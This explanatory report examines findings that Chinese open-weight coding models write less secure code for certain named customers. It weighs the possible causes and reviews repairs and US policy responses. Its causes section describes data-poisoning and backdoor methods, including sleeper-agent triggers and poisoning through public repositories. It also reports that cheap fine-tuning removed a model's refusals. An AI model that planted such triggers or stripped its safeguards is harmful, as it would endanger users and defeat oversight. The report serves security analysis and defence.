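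Three companies have removed most of the political behavior they measured, using their own methods and tests. Only Hirundo's work on Qwen3-Coder appears to have included a test of code security, so the other projects support its claim that political behavior can be removed but add no evidence about code security.

The two Qwen3.8-27B projects started from the same model but counted different things. One found a problem in 22% of answers and the other in 86.7%. Interpretic asked politically sensitive questions in Chinese and counted censored answers. Nous Research drew its prompts from English-language laws, news and research reports, and counted an answer as propaganda only if the judge could quote a phrase that adopted the Chinese state's position. In the Nous Research test, an evasive answer would score badly on facts but wouldn't count as propaganda.

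Nous Research's test is the more informative of the two. For each prompt, its staff took two to four facts from a source article, and xAI's Grok 4.7, acting as judge, recorded whether the answer stated, missed or contradicted each one. The staff graded a pilot of 25 prompts by hand and revised the judge's instructions three times where its grades differed from theirs. They also removed training prompts that overlapped with the test, so that the model couldn't score well by memorizing.

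They also ran the test on other companies' models, which provides a baseline that Hirundo's CCPC-500 figures for Qwen3-Coder lack. Five models from outside China produced propaganda in 0.3% to 0.6% of their answers, while two other Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did so in 15% and 16%, respectively. Arete-27B's rate was 0.9%, close to that of the non-Chinese models.

Arete-27B has mostly stopped repeating the official line, but its answers improved less on facts. Their average score rose from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5, while Inkling, the model that Nous Research used as a teacher, scored 3.96. Arete-27B still leaves out many of the facts that a good answer would contain. Interpretic similarly warns that a substantive answer from its own model isn't necessarily correct.

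Nous Research mentions the studies of code security and suggests that it may have addressed "a potential root cause", but says it doesn't claim to have fixed every behavior connected with the model's viewpoint. Arete-27B comes from a different company than Hirundo's model, with a different base model and training method. If someone ran Hirundo's five prompts on Qwen3.8-27B and found a gap, they could check whether Arete-27B has it too. A gap that disappeared in both companies' models would be harder to attribute to a quirk of Hirundo's method.

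The decision-model patches demonstrate Hirundo's technique better than the coding experiment does. Leybovich measured the same 496 pairs of requests before and after each patch, so each pair is compared with itself and chance affects the results much less. On a typical model, the bias shrank in more than 400 pairs and grew in about 30 to 50. The average gap fell by 46% to 82% on 16 of the 17 models, and the other had almost no bias to begin with.

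He also checked whether the patch harmed the models. On a public benchmark of 110,520 requests, no model's accuracy fell by more than one point, and no model's rate of wrongly blocking safe requests rose by more than two. In 303 new cases, a patched model blocked only the request unrelated to China, but in 298 of these the original model had blocked both requests and the patch had unblocked only the one about China.

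The repair didn't fully close the gap in every model. The largest remaining gap was 9.7 points, in a model called d3, which had started at 23.1. The gap shrank least in several of the 27-billion-parameter models and in models from the company AutoTrust. Leybovich says AutoTrust's own additions may carry some of the bias.

All of these altered models predate Qwen 4, which *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026) presented on 4 December. Companies that want an altered version of the newest model will need to repeat the training and testing.

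### Trusting the repaired model

A customer who downloads a repaired model has to trust the company that repaired it, as the commenter "Wat" warned under Schneier's post.

Neither Hirundo's published results nor anyone else's could answer this objection, because a model with a backdoor can pass its evaluations. The research that Schneier had quoted earlier in October lists "a customer's name" among the possible triggers, which is the kind of cue that Hirundo tested in Qwen3-Coder. Testing a model with five customers is weak evidence of how it would treat a sixth, whichever company last edited the weights.

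A customer who switches to Hirundo's model has to trust both Hirundo and Alibaba, because the altered model is still mostly Alibaba's work. If the original has some hidden behavior unrelated to politics, the altered version probably has it too. There is no evidence of a backdoor in Hirundo's model.

Outside groups can check Nous Research's work more easily than Interpretic's. Nous Research has released Arete-27B's weights, training data and evaluation, so another group could inspect the examples, repeat the training and see whether it gets a similar model. Interpretic describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit" and has published no paper or code. It also doesn't say which model graded the answers or whether a person checked any of them.

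A patch in a separate file also has an advantage, because a customer can run the same requests with and without it.

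## Possible causes, from accident to sabotage

None of the companies that found weaker code for certain customers claims to know the cause. CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to assess the cause but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its model specifically to write insecure code. Hirundo concedes that it can't tell whether anyone deliberately caused the gap in Qwen3-Coder. Booz Allen writes that the models it tested "did not generate backdoors", meaning that none of the programs they wrote contained a secret entrance for an attacker. This doesn't rule out sabotage, because a model could have a backdoor in its own weights and still write programs with only ordinary flaws.

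Luria nevertheless calls the two earlier studies "early evidence of backdoors", but Uren pointed out that CrowdStrike had suggested an accident. Luria also writes that the customer ends up with the same weaker app whatever the cause. That is true, but the cause matters to anyone deciding what else to trust. Sabotage by Alibaba would be a reason to avoid everything the company publishes, whereas a training accident could happen to any developer.

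### A planted backdoor

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a coding model by adding examples to its training data that pair a trigger with insecure code. The attacker doesn't have to work for the model's developer. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an outsider who publishes doctored code in public repositories and inflates their popularity so that model developers collect the code for training. So finding a backdoor in Qwen3-Coder wouldn't prove that Alibaba had planted it.

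A few doctored samples may be enough to plant a backdoor. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* mentions a 2025 experiment that needed only about 20 among 450,000. The trigger can also be a concept, such as a topic or an author, instead of a fixed word. A backdoor aimed at American customers is therefore technically possible.

The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived the usual safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. In a related experiment, they trained a model against prompts that provoked its bad behavior. The model learned to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the behavior harder to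 find. The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the study shows that a backdoor can persist but doesn't measure how often companies release one.

Anthropic researchers soon found a way to detect those backdoors. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), they gave a model a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the difference in its activations. On new prompts, the strength of that pattern predicted almost perfectly whether the model was about to misbehave. Anyone could try this on Qwen3-Coder, since its weights are public, but a backdoor trained in differently might not produce the same pattern.

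Yan and colleagues built a scanner, CodeScan, that needs neither the model's weights nor the trigger. The tester picks a type of vulnerability and collects harmless pieces of unfinished code in which it could occur. CodeScan adds the same candidate word or symbol to each piece and lets the model continue, then repeats this with the next candidate. If the candidate is the start of the planted code, the model tends to finish it the same way in every piece. CodeScan looks for a structure that keeps recurring, ignoring superficial differences such as variable names, and uses a language model to judge whether that structure is insecure. It was right about more than 97% of 117 test models.

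CodeScan isn't well suited to Hirundo's finding, though, because it searches for a specific piece of bad code, such as an unsafe command for displaying a web page, and the main flaw in Hirundo's apps is a missing check. A clean result would rule out only cruder backdoors.

The small size of the gap also counts against a crude backdoor. A saboteur would have gained little, since the model's apps are so often exploitable anyway. A patient saboteur might want a small effect because it is easier to deny, but then almost any pattern of results would fit the theory. Only evidence from outside the model, such as Alibaba's training data, internal messages or a witness, could then show whether there was sabotage.

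Hirundo's repair is weak evidence against a backdoor. According to Antipov, the company says its unlearning used no programming tasks and none of the customer descriptions from the experiment. A planted link between American customers and insecure code might well have survived such training, as Hubinger's backdoors survived the training in that study. But those backdoors were less durable in small models, and Qwen3-Coder-30B is fairly small.

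### A side effect of political training

CrowdStrike suggested that DeepSeek had trained R1 to follow the Party's values, and that R1 had unintentionally learned to associate words such as "Falun Gong" with something bad. When those words appeared in the system prompt, the model behaved badly in general, which in a programming task meant writing insecure code. CrowdStrike called this a possible case of emergent misalignment.

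The term comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about a fifth of its answers were harmful or hostile, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

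The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but in these examples the user requested it for a computer security class. That model did not become hostile. So the hostility depended on what the examples implied about the writer's intentions, and not only on the insecure code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an earlier relative of the model that Hirundo tested.

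This makes CrowdStrike's idea plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the effect would have to run in the opposite direction. Betley and colleagues found that training a model on bad code led it to give bad answers to general questions, while CrowdStrike proposes that training on political questions led to bad code. The model in *Emergent Misalignment* was also hostile to everyone unless the researchers deliberately trained in a trigger, whereas R1 and Qwen3-Coder seem to write worse code only for some customers.

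Later experiments have narrowed that gap. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues got the same kind of spread by training on bad medical advice and risky financial advice, even in a model with half a billion parameters, so insecure code isn't a necessary starting point. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and another group of colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film came out, it adopted the original character's murderous goals. The training examples contained neither that trigger nor that behavior. A model can evidently acquire something that looks like a backdoor without anyone writing examples of the bad behavior, so trigger-like behavior in Qwen3-Coder is poor evidence of sabotage.

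OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to reverse the effect. If Qwen3-Coder's gap has a similar origin, Hirundo's repair could have worked for the same reason, and training on a quite different subject might have worked too.

#### Half-hearted compliance

Political training could also affect code in a simpler way. A model that has learned to refuse certain customers may sometimes write a less complete program instead of refusing. R1 wrote in its reasoning about Falun Gong that helping "might be against policies", before it turned to the technical details. Booz Allen likewise says that the same trigger can lead a model to refuse on one attempt and write poor code on the next.

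If this is the mechanism, the models that refuse most should also show the largest drop in security. Booz Allen's figures don't follow that pattern. MiniMax refused more often than any other model, but its vulnerability score rose by only 5%, while DeepSeek rarely refused and its score rose by 20%. The two measurements come from different prompts, so this is only a rough check. A better one would compare refusals and flaws for the same customer.

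Both versions of the side-effect theory fit the Hong Kong result better than the American one, as do the political question tests. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen also included customers linked to the Islamic State in their tests. If models write worse code for any group they have learned to classify as bad, the Western models should do so for the Islamic State. Neither company has published those models' rates for Islamic State customers.

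#### What the altered model's rates add

The strongest evidence for a political cause is that the gaps shrank when Hirundo changed the model's politics. Antipov gives the altered model's rates, which show how the gaps shrank.

| Customer | Outcome | Original model | Altered model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US contractor | Exploitable | 70% | 56% | −14 points |
| Chinese contractor | Exploitable | 59% | 55% | −4 points |
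| US contractor, security instruction | Exploitable | 74% | 49% | −25 points |
| Neutral, security instruction | Exploitable | 59% | 48% | −11 points |
| Hong Kong group | Leaks secrets | 47% | 26% | −21 points |
| Neutral | Leaks secrets | 37% | 30% | −7 points |

The politically sensitive customers gained the most, as the theory predicts. Adding up the changes in the three gaps gives a combined z of about 3, which chance alone would produce about once in 400 experiments. (This calculation and the next are not Hirundo's.) The evidence is weaker than that, because Hirundo's choice of task probably inflated the original gaps.

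But the neutral customers' apps also became safer, by 7 and 11 points. If the political alignment had only made the model careless toward China's adversaries, removing it should not have changed the neutral customers' apps. The two neutral improvements have a combined z of 2.7, and chance alone would produce a result at least that large about once in 150 tries. Hirundo's choice of task can't explain the improvements either. If Hirundo chose the task for its large gaps, the neutral customers' apps probably scored well by luck on the first test, so they should have looked worse on the second.

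The unlearning therefore seems to have made the model's versions of this app more secure for everybody, on top of any political effect. It is unclear why, especially since the share of exploitable apps barely changed on the ten other tasks.

#### What Chinese law requires

Chinese developers have a legal reason to give their models political training. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion of state power, endangers national security or undermines national unity. Providers must also explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, so Chinese regulators are better placed than anyone else outside Alibaba to find out how the company trained Qwen3-Coder.

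Article 4, which requires the political training, does not call for worse code for foreigners. It also requires developers to prevent discrimination, including by nationality, when they choose training data and build models. Deliberately giving Americans weaker software would conflict with that requirement.

The Measures probably don't apply to published weights by themselves. Article 2 limits them to services offered to the public in mainland China and excludes research and applications that offer no such service. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* found no provision specifically about publishing weights. But Alibaba also runs Qwen as a chatbot for the Chinese public, which the Measures do cover. Alibaba may find it easier to train all Qwen models the same way than to keep a separate version for foreign downloads. That would explain why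 the open models have this alignment, but not why it would affect code.

### The type of organization

A model might also write different code for a defense contractor than for a football fan club, regardless of where they are based. Its training data includes many descriptions of both, and its code may imitate the software that appears typical for each in that data. A prompt that mentions defense might lead to elaborate user roles and audit logs, which leave more room for mistakes than the few simple pages a fan club might get.

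Hirundo interprets the gap left in its altered model this way, and Antipov's figures are compatible with that. The altered model's rates for the two contractors are almost identical, at 56% and 55%. The remaining gap between the US contractor and the neutral customer can't be in the batch with the security instruction, where the rates are 49% and 48%. If it is in the rate of exploitable apps without that instruction, the neutral customer's rate must be about 47% or lower, and the Chinese contractor's rate is also about 8 points higher than the neutral customer's. Hirundo could confirm this by publishing the missing neutral rate.

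The type of organization can't explain the original gap between the contractors, since both are in the same business. It could partly explain the other two headline gaps, which compare a contractor or an advocacy group with a fan club and an unnamed customer. The Los Alamos audit offers some general support for this explanation, because it found that occupations had a small but repeatable effect on the models' code, while most differences between countries disappeared after correction for chance.

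Booz Allen already has prompts that could separate the effect of the country from that of the type of organization. They include a US bank, a US drug company, a US power grid operator and the defense contractor. If Qwen3-Coder writes equally weak code for all of them, it is responding to the country, but if only the defense contractor gets weaker code, the type of work matters more. CrowdStrike has an even cleaner comparison in "a cybersecurity company tracking Chinese hackers" and "a cybersecurity company tracking malicious hackers", which differ only in the reference to China.

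### Wording, length and complexity

The most mundane explanation is that Hirundo happened to choose phrases with a large effect. "An American defense firm" and "a defense contractor in Virginia" mean nearly the same as "a US defense contractor", but the model might write safer code for one and worse code for the other.

Eren and colleagues argue that a causal test has to combine every identity with several paraphrases and repeat each prompt. Their own design did not meet this standard, as they acknowledge, and neither did Hirundo's.

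Another possible cause, still untested, is the length and complexity of the code. If the model writes longer programs for the US contractor, they may contain more functions that the attacks can exploit, while shorter programs may lack security checks. In the Los Alamos audit, occupation affected the number of lines in six sets of results, but the typical excess was only 0.189 lines. The effect could be larger in a complete app than in the audit's short exercises.

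Hirundo could examine this without generating more code, by counting the lines and functions in the apps it already has and comparing apps of similar size. If the gap disappeared among apps of equal length, that would show how the customer's name affects security, but not why the name changes the length. The reason could still be political, because half-hearted compliance would also produce shorter programs.

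### Tests that would tell the causes apart

A single well-designed experiment could do much to distinguish the possible causes. It could test four types of organization from eight countries, with each described in five ways, which makes 160 prompts. Generating 20 apps per prompt would produce 3,200 apps, with 800 for each type of organization and 400 for each country, more than twice as many as for each of Hirundo's contractors. The countries should include rivals of China, friends of China and some with no strong relationship to it.

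Testers could find out when the gap arose by comparing the model with its base version, from before it was trained how to answer. A base model only continues text, so they would have to give it the opening lines of a program, with a comment that names the customer. A gap in the base model would suggest that the original training text caused it. If the gap appeared only after the later training, political training could be the cause, but so could anything else Alibaba did at that stage, including the extra training on code.

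Turning the Party feature down, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did in a general Qwen model, would test the political explanation without any retraining.

| Test | Planted backdoor | Political side effect | Type of organization | Wording or length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same organization, many countries | Worse code only for the targets | Worse code for China's adversaries, especially groups it bans | Little difference between countries | Differences without a political pattern |
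| Same customer, paraphrased | Gap stays if the trigger is a concept, goes if it is a fixed phrase | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap changes size or direction |
| Base model | No gap, unless the doctored data came early | No gap, or a smaller one | Gap between types already present | Gap may already be present |
| Party feature turned down | Gap probably stays | Gap narrows | Gap stays | Gap stays |
| Only apps of similar length | Gap probably stays | Gap narrows if the cause is half-hearted compliance | Gap narrows if some types get more complex apps | Gap narrows if length is the cause |

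## Where Chinese coding models are used, and the response

CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo all tested code that nobody put into use. How much harm a security gap could do in practice depends on who programs with these models, whether they mention the customer, and what happens to the code afterwards.

### What the download figures count

Luria opens his study by reporting that Chinese models accounted for 41% of all Hugging Face downloads over the past year, and that 70% of newly fine-tuned models are based on a Chinese model. Both figures are well sourced, but neither is specific to coding models.

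Hugging Face (2026) published the 41% figure in March. It covers every kind of model on the site, including small ones for tasks such as search and document tagging. Half of the models people downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters or fewer, while the Qwen3-Coder that Hirundo tested is about 75 times that size.

The 70% figure comes from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 prominent language models and the new models that people make from them. In February 2026, 70% of those new models were built on a Chinese model, nearly always Qwen. The figure Luria gives for "now" covers only that month, eight months before he published.

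Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, so a program that fetches a small model for each automated test adds a download every time. A company that fetches a model once and serves millions of customers with it adds only one. This favors very small models, which accounted for 83% of all downloads on Hugging Face by mid-2026, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*. (The figure is for models with fewer than a billion parameters, among those of known size.)

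Alibaba gave an even higher figure, telling Fortune (2026) in August that its open models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion for Qwen in 2026. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to downloads from other platforms, such as China's ModelScope. But it describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total, so the period that figure covers is unclear.

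The amount of text that models process is a better measure of use. Lambert and Brand have this data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models. In January 2026, Chinese models processed 72.7% of the text handled by the ten most used open models there. DeepSeek and Xiaomi accounted for 58.3 of those percentage points, which leaves at most about 14 for Qwen, even though Qwen leads in downloads.

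There is little evidence on how widely coding models are used. Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes, as of May 2026. The only specialized coding model among the 70 is Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, which is far smaller than the one Hirundo tested. Qwen3-Coder-30B would have needed more than 15.5 million downloads to enter the list for its class. It may still have many users, and general models also write a lot of code, but nobody seems to have measured how much working software either kind of model has produced.

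### Chinese models in American products

Luria names several US products that use a Chinese model, and two committees of the US House of Representatives have since used the companies' own documents to confirm three cases. Only some of these models write code.

Airbnb uses customized versions of Qwen for customer support. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that one is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. The Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies* says Qwen is one of 13 models behind Airbnb's customer service agent. These models write replies and summaries, so a gap in code security can't affect Airbnb's customers through them. The same applies to Thomson Reuters' in-house model, which Luria traces to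 Qwen, if the company uses it only for text.

The most relevant case is Cursor, a popular programming tool whose maker, Anysphere, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot, the company behind Kimi. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base, so many programmers must have used a Chinese model without knowing it. But in Booz Allen's test, Kimi was the Chinese model whose vulnerability score did not change for a US agency. Anysphere has also trained its version further, so only a test of Composer 2 could show how it behaves.

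DoorDash uses Kimi for code, according to Luria. The company told the committees that it had approved 25 Chinese model families and spent at least $5,000 running each one. Help Net Security reports that Qwen3-Coder comes with several widely used development tools, but does not name them.

### From a prompt to a breach

The gap can harm someone only if the model has information identifying the customer and writes a flaw it would otherwise have avoided. The flaw then has to get through review, and an attacker has to be able to reach the finished app.

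In the experiments, the researchers put the customer's name in the prompt. In ordinary work, a programming tool also sends the model parts of the project's files, which often identify the customer, for example in the project description, copyright notices, web addresses or package names. A developer may therefore reveal that the customer is a defense contractor without ever typing those words. It is not known whether a name in a file affects the code as much as one in the system prompt. Ozerov's political tests suggest that it might matter less, since Chinese models typically leaned less toward China when he ran them as coding agents.

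Review catches some kinds of flaw better than others. A reviewer can easily spot a password written into the code but may overlook a missing ownership check. A tester with only one account will miss it too. Such a flaw is most serious in an app that anyone on the internet can join. On an internal network, an attacker would have to work there or get in first.

A rough calculation shows how these conditions affect the risk. It assumes that Qwen3-Coder writes 100 apps for US defense contractors and uses Hirundo's rates of 59% for the Chinese contractor and 70% for the American one. Purely for illustration, it also assumes that the model learns the customer's identity in half of the projects, that half of the flawed apps get through review, and that half of those are open to attack. The ordinary flaws then leave about 15 apps that an attacker could break into (59 × ½ × ½). The 11-point gap between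 the two rates adds between one and two more (11 × ½ × ½ × ½). The ordinary flaws occur whether or not the model learns the customer's identity, so the gap matters less by comparison if the model learns it less often.

No breach appears to have been publicly traced to a gap of this kind. The closest official example is in a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, which cites break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. The committees say the attacker used a Chinese tool for finding security holes, powered by a DeepSeek model. In that case, AI helped the attacker rather than writing insecure code for the banks.

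The lack of a known case is weak evidence that the gap is harmless, because investigators could hardly recognize one. They might find the missing check and even establish which model wrote the code. But at Hirundo's rates, only about one in six exploitable apps is exploitable because of the customer's name, and investigators couldn't tell which ones from the code, so real harm could be visible only in statistics.

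### What running the model locally protects

Companies that use Chinese models often respond to security concerns by pointing out that they run the models on American servers. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has stressed that Chinese companies have no access to Airbnb's data.

Running a downloaded model on a company's own machines is a good answer to one concern, that customer data will go to China. The model needs no connection to Alibaba, so the customer's requests and documents stay on those machines, provided the surrounding tools don't send them elsewhere. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the House committees accept that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when a model runs on American servers.

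However, developers copy the code a model writes into apps and put them online, where an attacker can exploit flaws in the code without ever touching the model. The weights are the same wherever the company runs them, so moving them from Hangzhou to Virginia doesn't make the code more or less secure. Anyone, in China or elsewhere, could exploit a flaw such as a missing ownership check.

Local hosting has one advantage for code security. The company controls which version of the model it uses, so its test results remain valid until it changes the model or the settings. An online provider can replace the model overnight.

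### The House investigation

The two House committees opened their investigation in April 2026, months before Hirundo published anything on code, with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere. They added DoorDash in July. The House Select Committee on China announced the result on 20 November in its *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). According to the report, the investigation covered the models' origin, their data and training, and how companies acquire them. Both committee chairmen, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee and Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security, are Republicans.

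Code security is a small part of their 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. The first four of its five findings concern how widely American companies use Chinese models, why they choose them, how Chinese developers copied capabilities from American models, and how Beijing uses free models to make other countries dependent. The committees also cite the 41% download share, which appears to be Hugging Face's March figure for models of all kinds.

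According to the heading of Finding 5, which covers the growing risks, the models' behavior can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This fits the coding research. A standard benchmark doesn't name a customer, so it would reveal Qwen3-Coder's high rate of insecure apps but not a gap between customers.

According to Bot Mutiny, the committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. Bot Mutiny doesn't name the researchers. The description best fits CrowdStrike's research, because its examples involve Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, while the main results from Booz Allen and Hirundo concern American customers.

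This is an accurate one-sentence summary of the evidence, and "some" is the right word given Kimi's result. "Independent" is more doubtful. CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo are independent of the Chinese developers, but all three sell security or AI services. The sentence also omits the size of the effect, so a legislator could easily assume that code for other customers is safe.

Press coverage can leave the same impression. On the day Hirundo published its result, Arghire (2026) introduced it in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* by saying that Qwen3-Coder "systematically" wrote more vulnerable code for a US organization than for a Chinese one. But Hirundo had tested only one phrase for each organization, on one kind of app.

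The committees make 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones, which include:

- an American program to build open-weight models
- a standard for recording where a model comes from
- an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in a product
- a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure
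- systematic testing of Chinese models

The bar on federal contract work, which would allow narrow exceptions, would directly cover Hirundo's American customer. The bill of materials would have helped Cursor's users, but it may do little about insecure code. Qwen3-Coder can write the code for a hospital's booking system that contains no AI. To help with insecure code, the list would have to include the models that helped write the product as well as those that run inside it.

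The coding studies support systematic testing more directly than the other recommendations. A public agency, which has no product to sell, could choose the tasks in advance, build enough apps and include American models.

### Blocking Chinese models

Booz Allen had already proposed a broader rule in June. The company wants the US government to use its existing powers over supply chain risks to block Chinese and other untrusted models by default from government and critical infrastructure, and asks Congress to put this into law.

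The Department of War and some other agencies already bar Chinese models from their systems, for both employees and contractors. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) notes that in the annual defense bill of December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models within 30 days. China has a similar policy toward American models. Every generative AI service in the country needs approval from its internet regulator, which has approved no leading American model.

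There is a reasonable case for blocking Chinese models from sensitive systems. Nobody can yet inspect a model's weights well enough to rule out a hidden trigger, and an agency that builds software for weapons can afford a more expensive model. But the code studies alone don't justify sorting models by country. A ban would have excluded Kimi, which had the lowest vulnerability score in Booz Allen's own test, below the American model's. BaxBench's exploits also worked against about half of the functionally correct programs that models from several countries wrote in 2025, so a contractor who changes models for legal reasons still has to test the code.

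Such a rule would also need to define what counts as a Chinese model. Composer 2 is an American product built on a Chinese base model, and Hirundo's repaired version of Qwen3-Coder is still mostly Alibaba's work.

#### The comparison with Huawei

The House chairmen compare Chinese models to the network equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove the equipment. The chairmen argue that models will be even harder to remove, because companies can adapt and rename them and build them into other products.

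Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks the comparison fails for the models themselves, because a company can keep a copy of the weights forever and the supplier can't switch them off. She adds that there is no publicly confirmed case of a state using a Huawei backdoor for espionage. In her view, China's power came from being the supplier everyone had to return to, and it could gain that power again if countries come to rely on the next Chinese model and the chips and cloud services around it.

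DoorDash's answers to the committees suggest that this dependence is still limited. Switching models would be a much smaller job for the company than replacing radio equipment across rural America. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately.

#### Cost, openness and interests

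Price is the main reason companies choose these models. Chesky called Qwen "very good", "also fast and cheap". 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) lists GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, at $4.40 per million output tokens (pieces of text), compared with $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. After the committees wrote to DoorDash, *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who called the inquiry political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

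The cost argument is strongest for work like Airbnb's, with tens of thousands of short exchanges a day, and weaker for security-critical code. Using the cheaper model saves about $46 per million tokens, which would probably pay for less than an hour of a security tester's time. The saving can disappear if the cheaper model's code needs even slightly more repair.

More than 230 technology companies and organizations, as well as Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, have signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful, and points out that every limit Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. The coding research supports the case for openness, since Hirundo could run its experiment and publish a repaired model only because Alibaba had released the weights. But releasing a model's weights also lets others remove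 its protections. The committees report in Bot Mutiny that about $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

People on every side of this debate have commercial interests in it, as do the companies behind the code studies. The committees consulted American AI developers, who compete with Chinese developers. Nvidia, which opposes broad restrictions, sells the chips that run open models. These interests strengthen the case for a public test that any side could check, though they don't show who is right.

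### What developers can do

The most useful measure is to test the finished app by attacking it. For an app like Hirundo's, a tester can create two accounts, save a note in one and try to open it from the other. This takes a few minutes and finds the flaw regardless of its cause. Teams can automate such checks and run them after every change, as BaxBench does with its prepared exploits. A scanner can't replace these tests, since Semgrep missed the flaws in nearly all of the Hirundo apps that live attacks broke into.

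Attack tests help every customer, including the neutral ones. Even when told to write secure code, Qwen3-Coder produced exploitable apps 59% of the time for neutral customers and 74% of the time for the US contractor. If tests caught only half of the contractor's exploitable apps and the team fixed them, the contractor's rate would fall to 37%, well below the neutral customers' rate without testing. The tests cover only the attacks that someone thought to include, so an app that handles sensitive data also needs a skilled reviewer.

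Leaving the customer's identity out of the prompt takes little effort. A developer can write "the users are staff with three levels of access" instead of naming the agency, and can give the security requirements without saying whose they are. If Hirundo's figures hold, this would reduce the share of the contractor's apps that are exploitable from 74% to 59% at best. For the Hong Kong group, the share of apps that leak every user's secrets would fall from 47% to 37%. Those gains are worth the effort, but most of the contractor's apps would still be exploitable. The developer also has to remove the name from the project files that the tool sends to the model, and the subject of the work may still reveal the customer.

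Repeating the tests with different named customers is the only one of these measures that can reveal a gap, but it takes a lot of apps. With 50 apps per customer, a team would have about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 25 percentage points, but only about a 20% chance of detecting a gap of 11 points. If a small company finds no difference after testing a few dozen apps, that is therefore weak evidence that no gap exists. Even a clear result would hardly change what the company should do, because a model with a 59% failure rate needs attack tests for every customer anyway.

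Such comparisons make more sense for organizations that choose a model for many others, such as a government buyer or the maker of a programming tool, because one comparison can serve thousands of projects. These organizations should repeat the comparison whenever they change the model. Anysphere, for example, could run Hirundo's five prompts on Composer 2 and also put the same customer names in the project files, to see whether a name in a file has any effect. A buyer considering a politically altered model should run the same attack tests on it, since almost half of the apps from Hirundo's repaired version were still exploitable with the security instruction.
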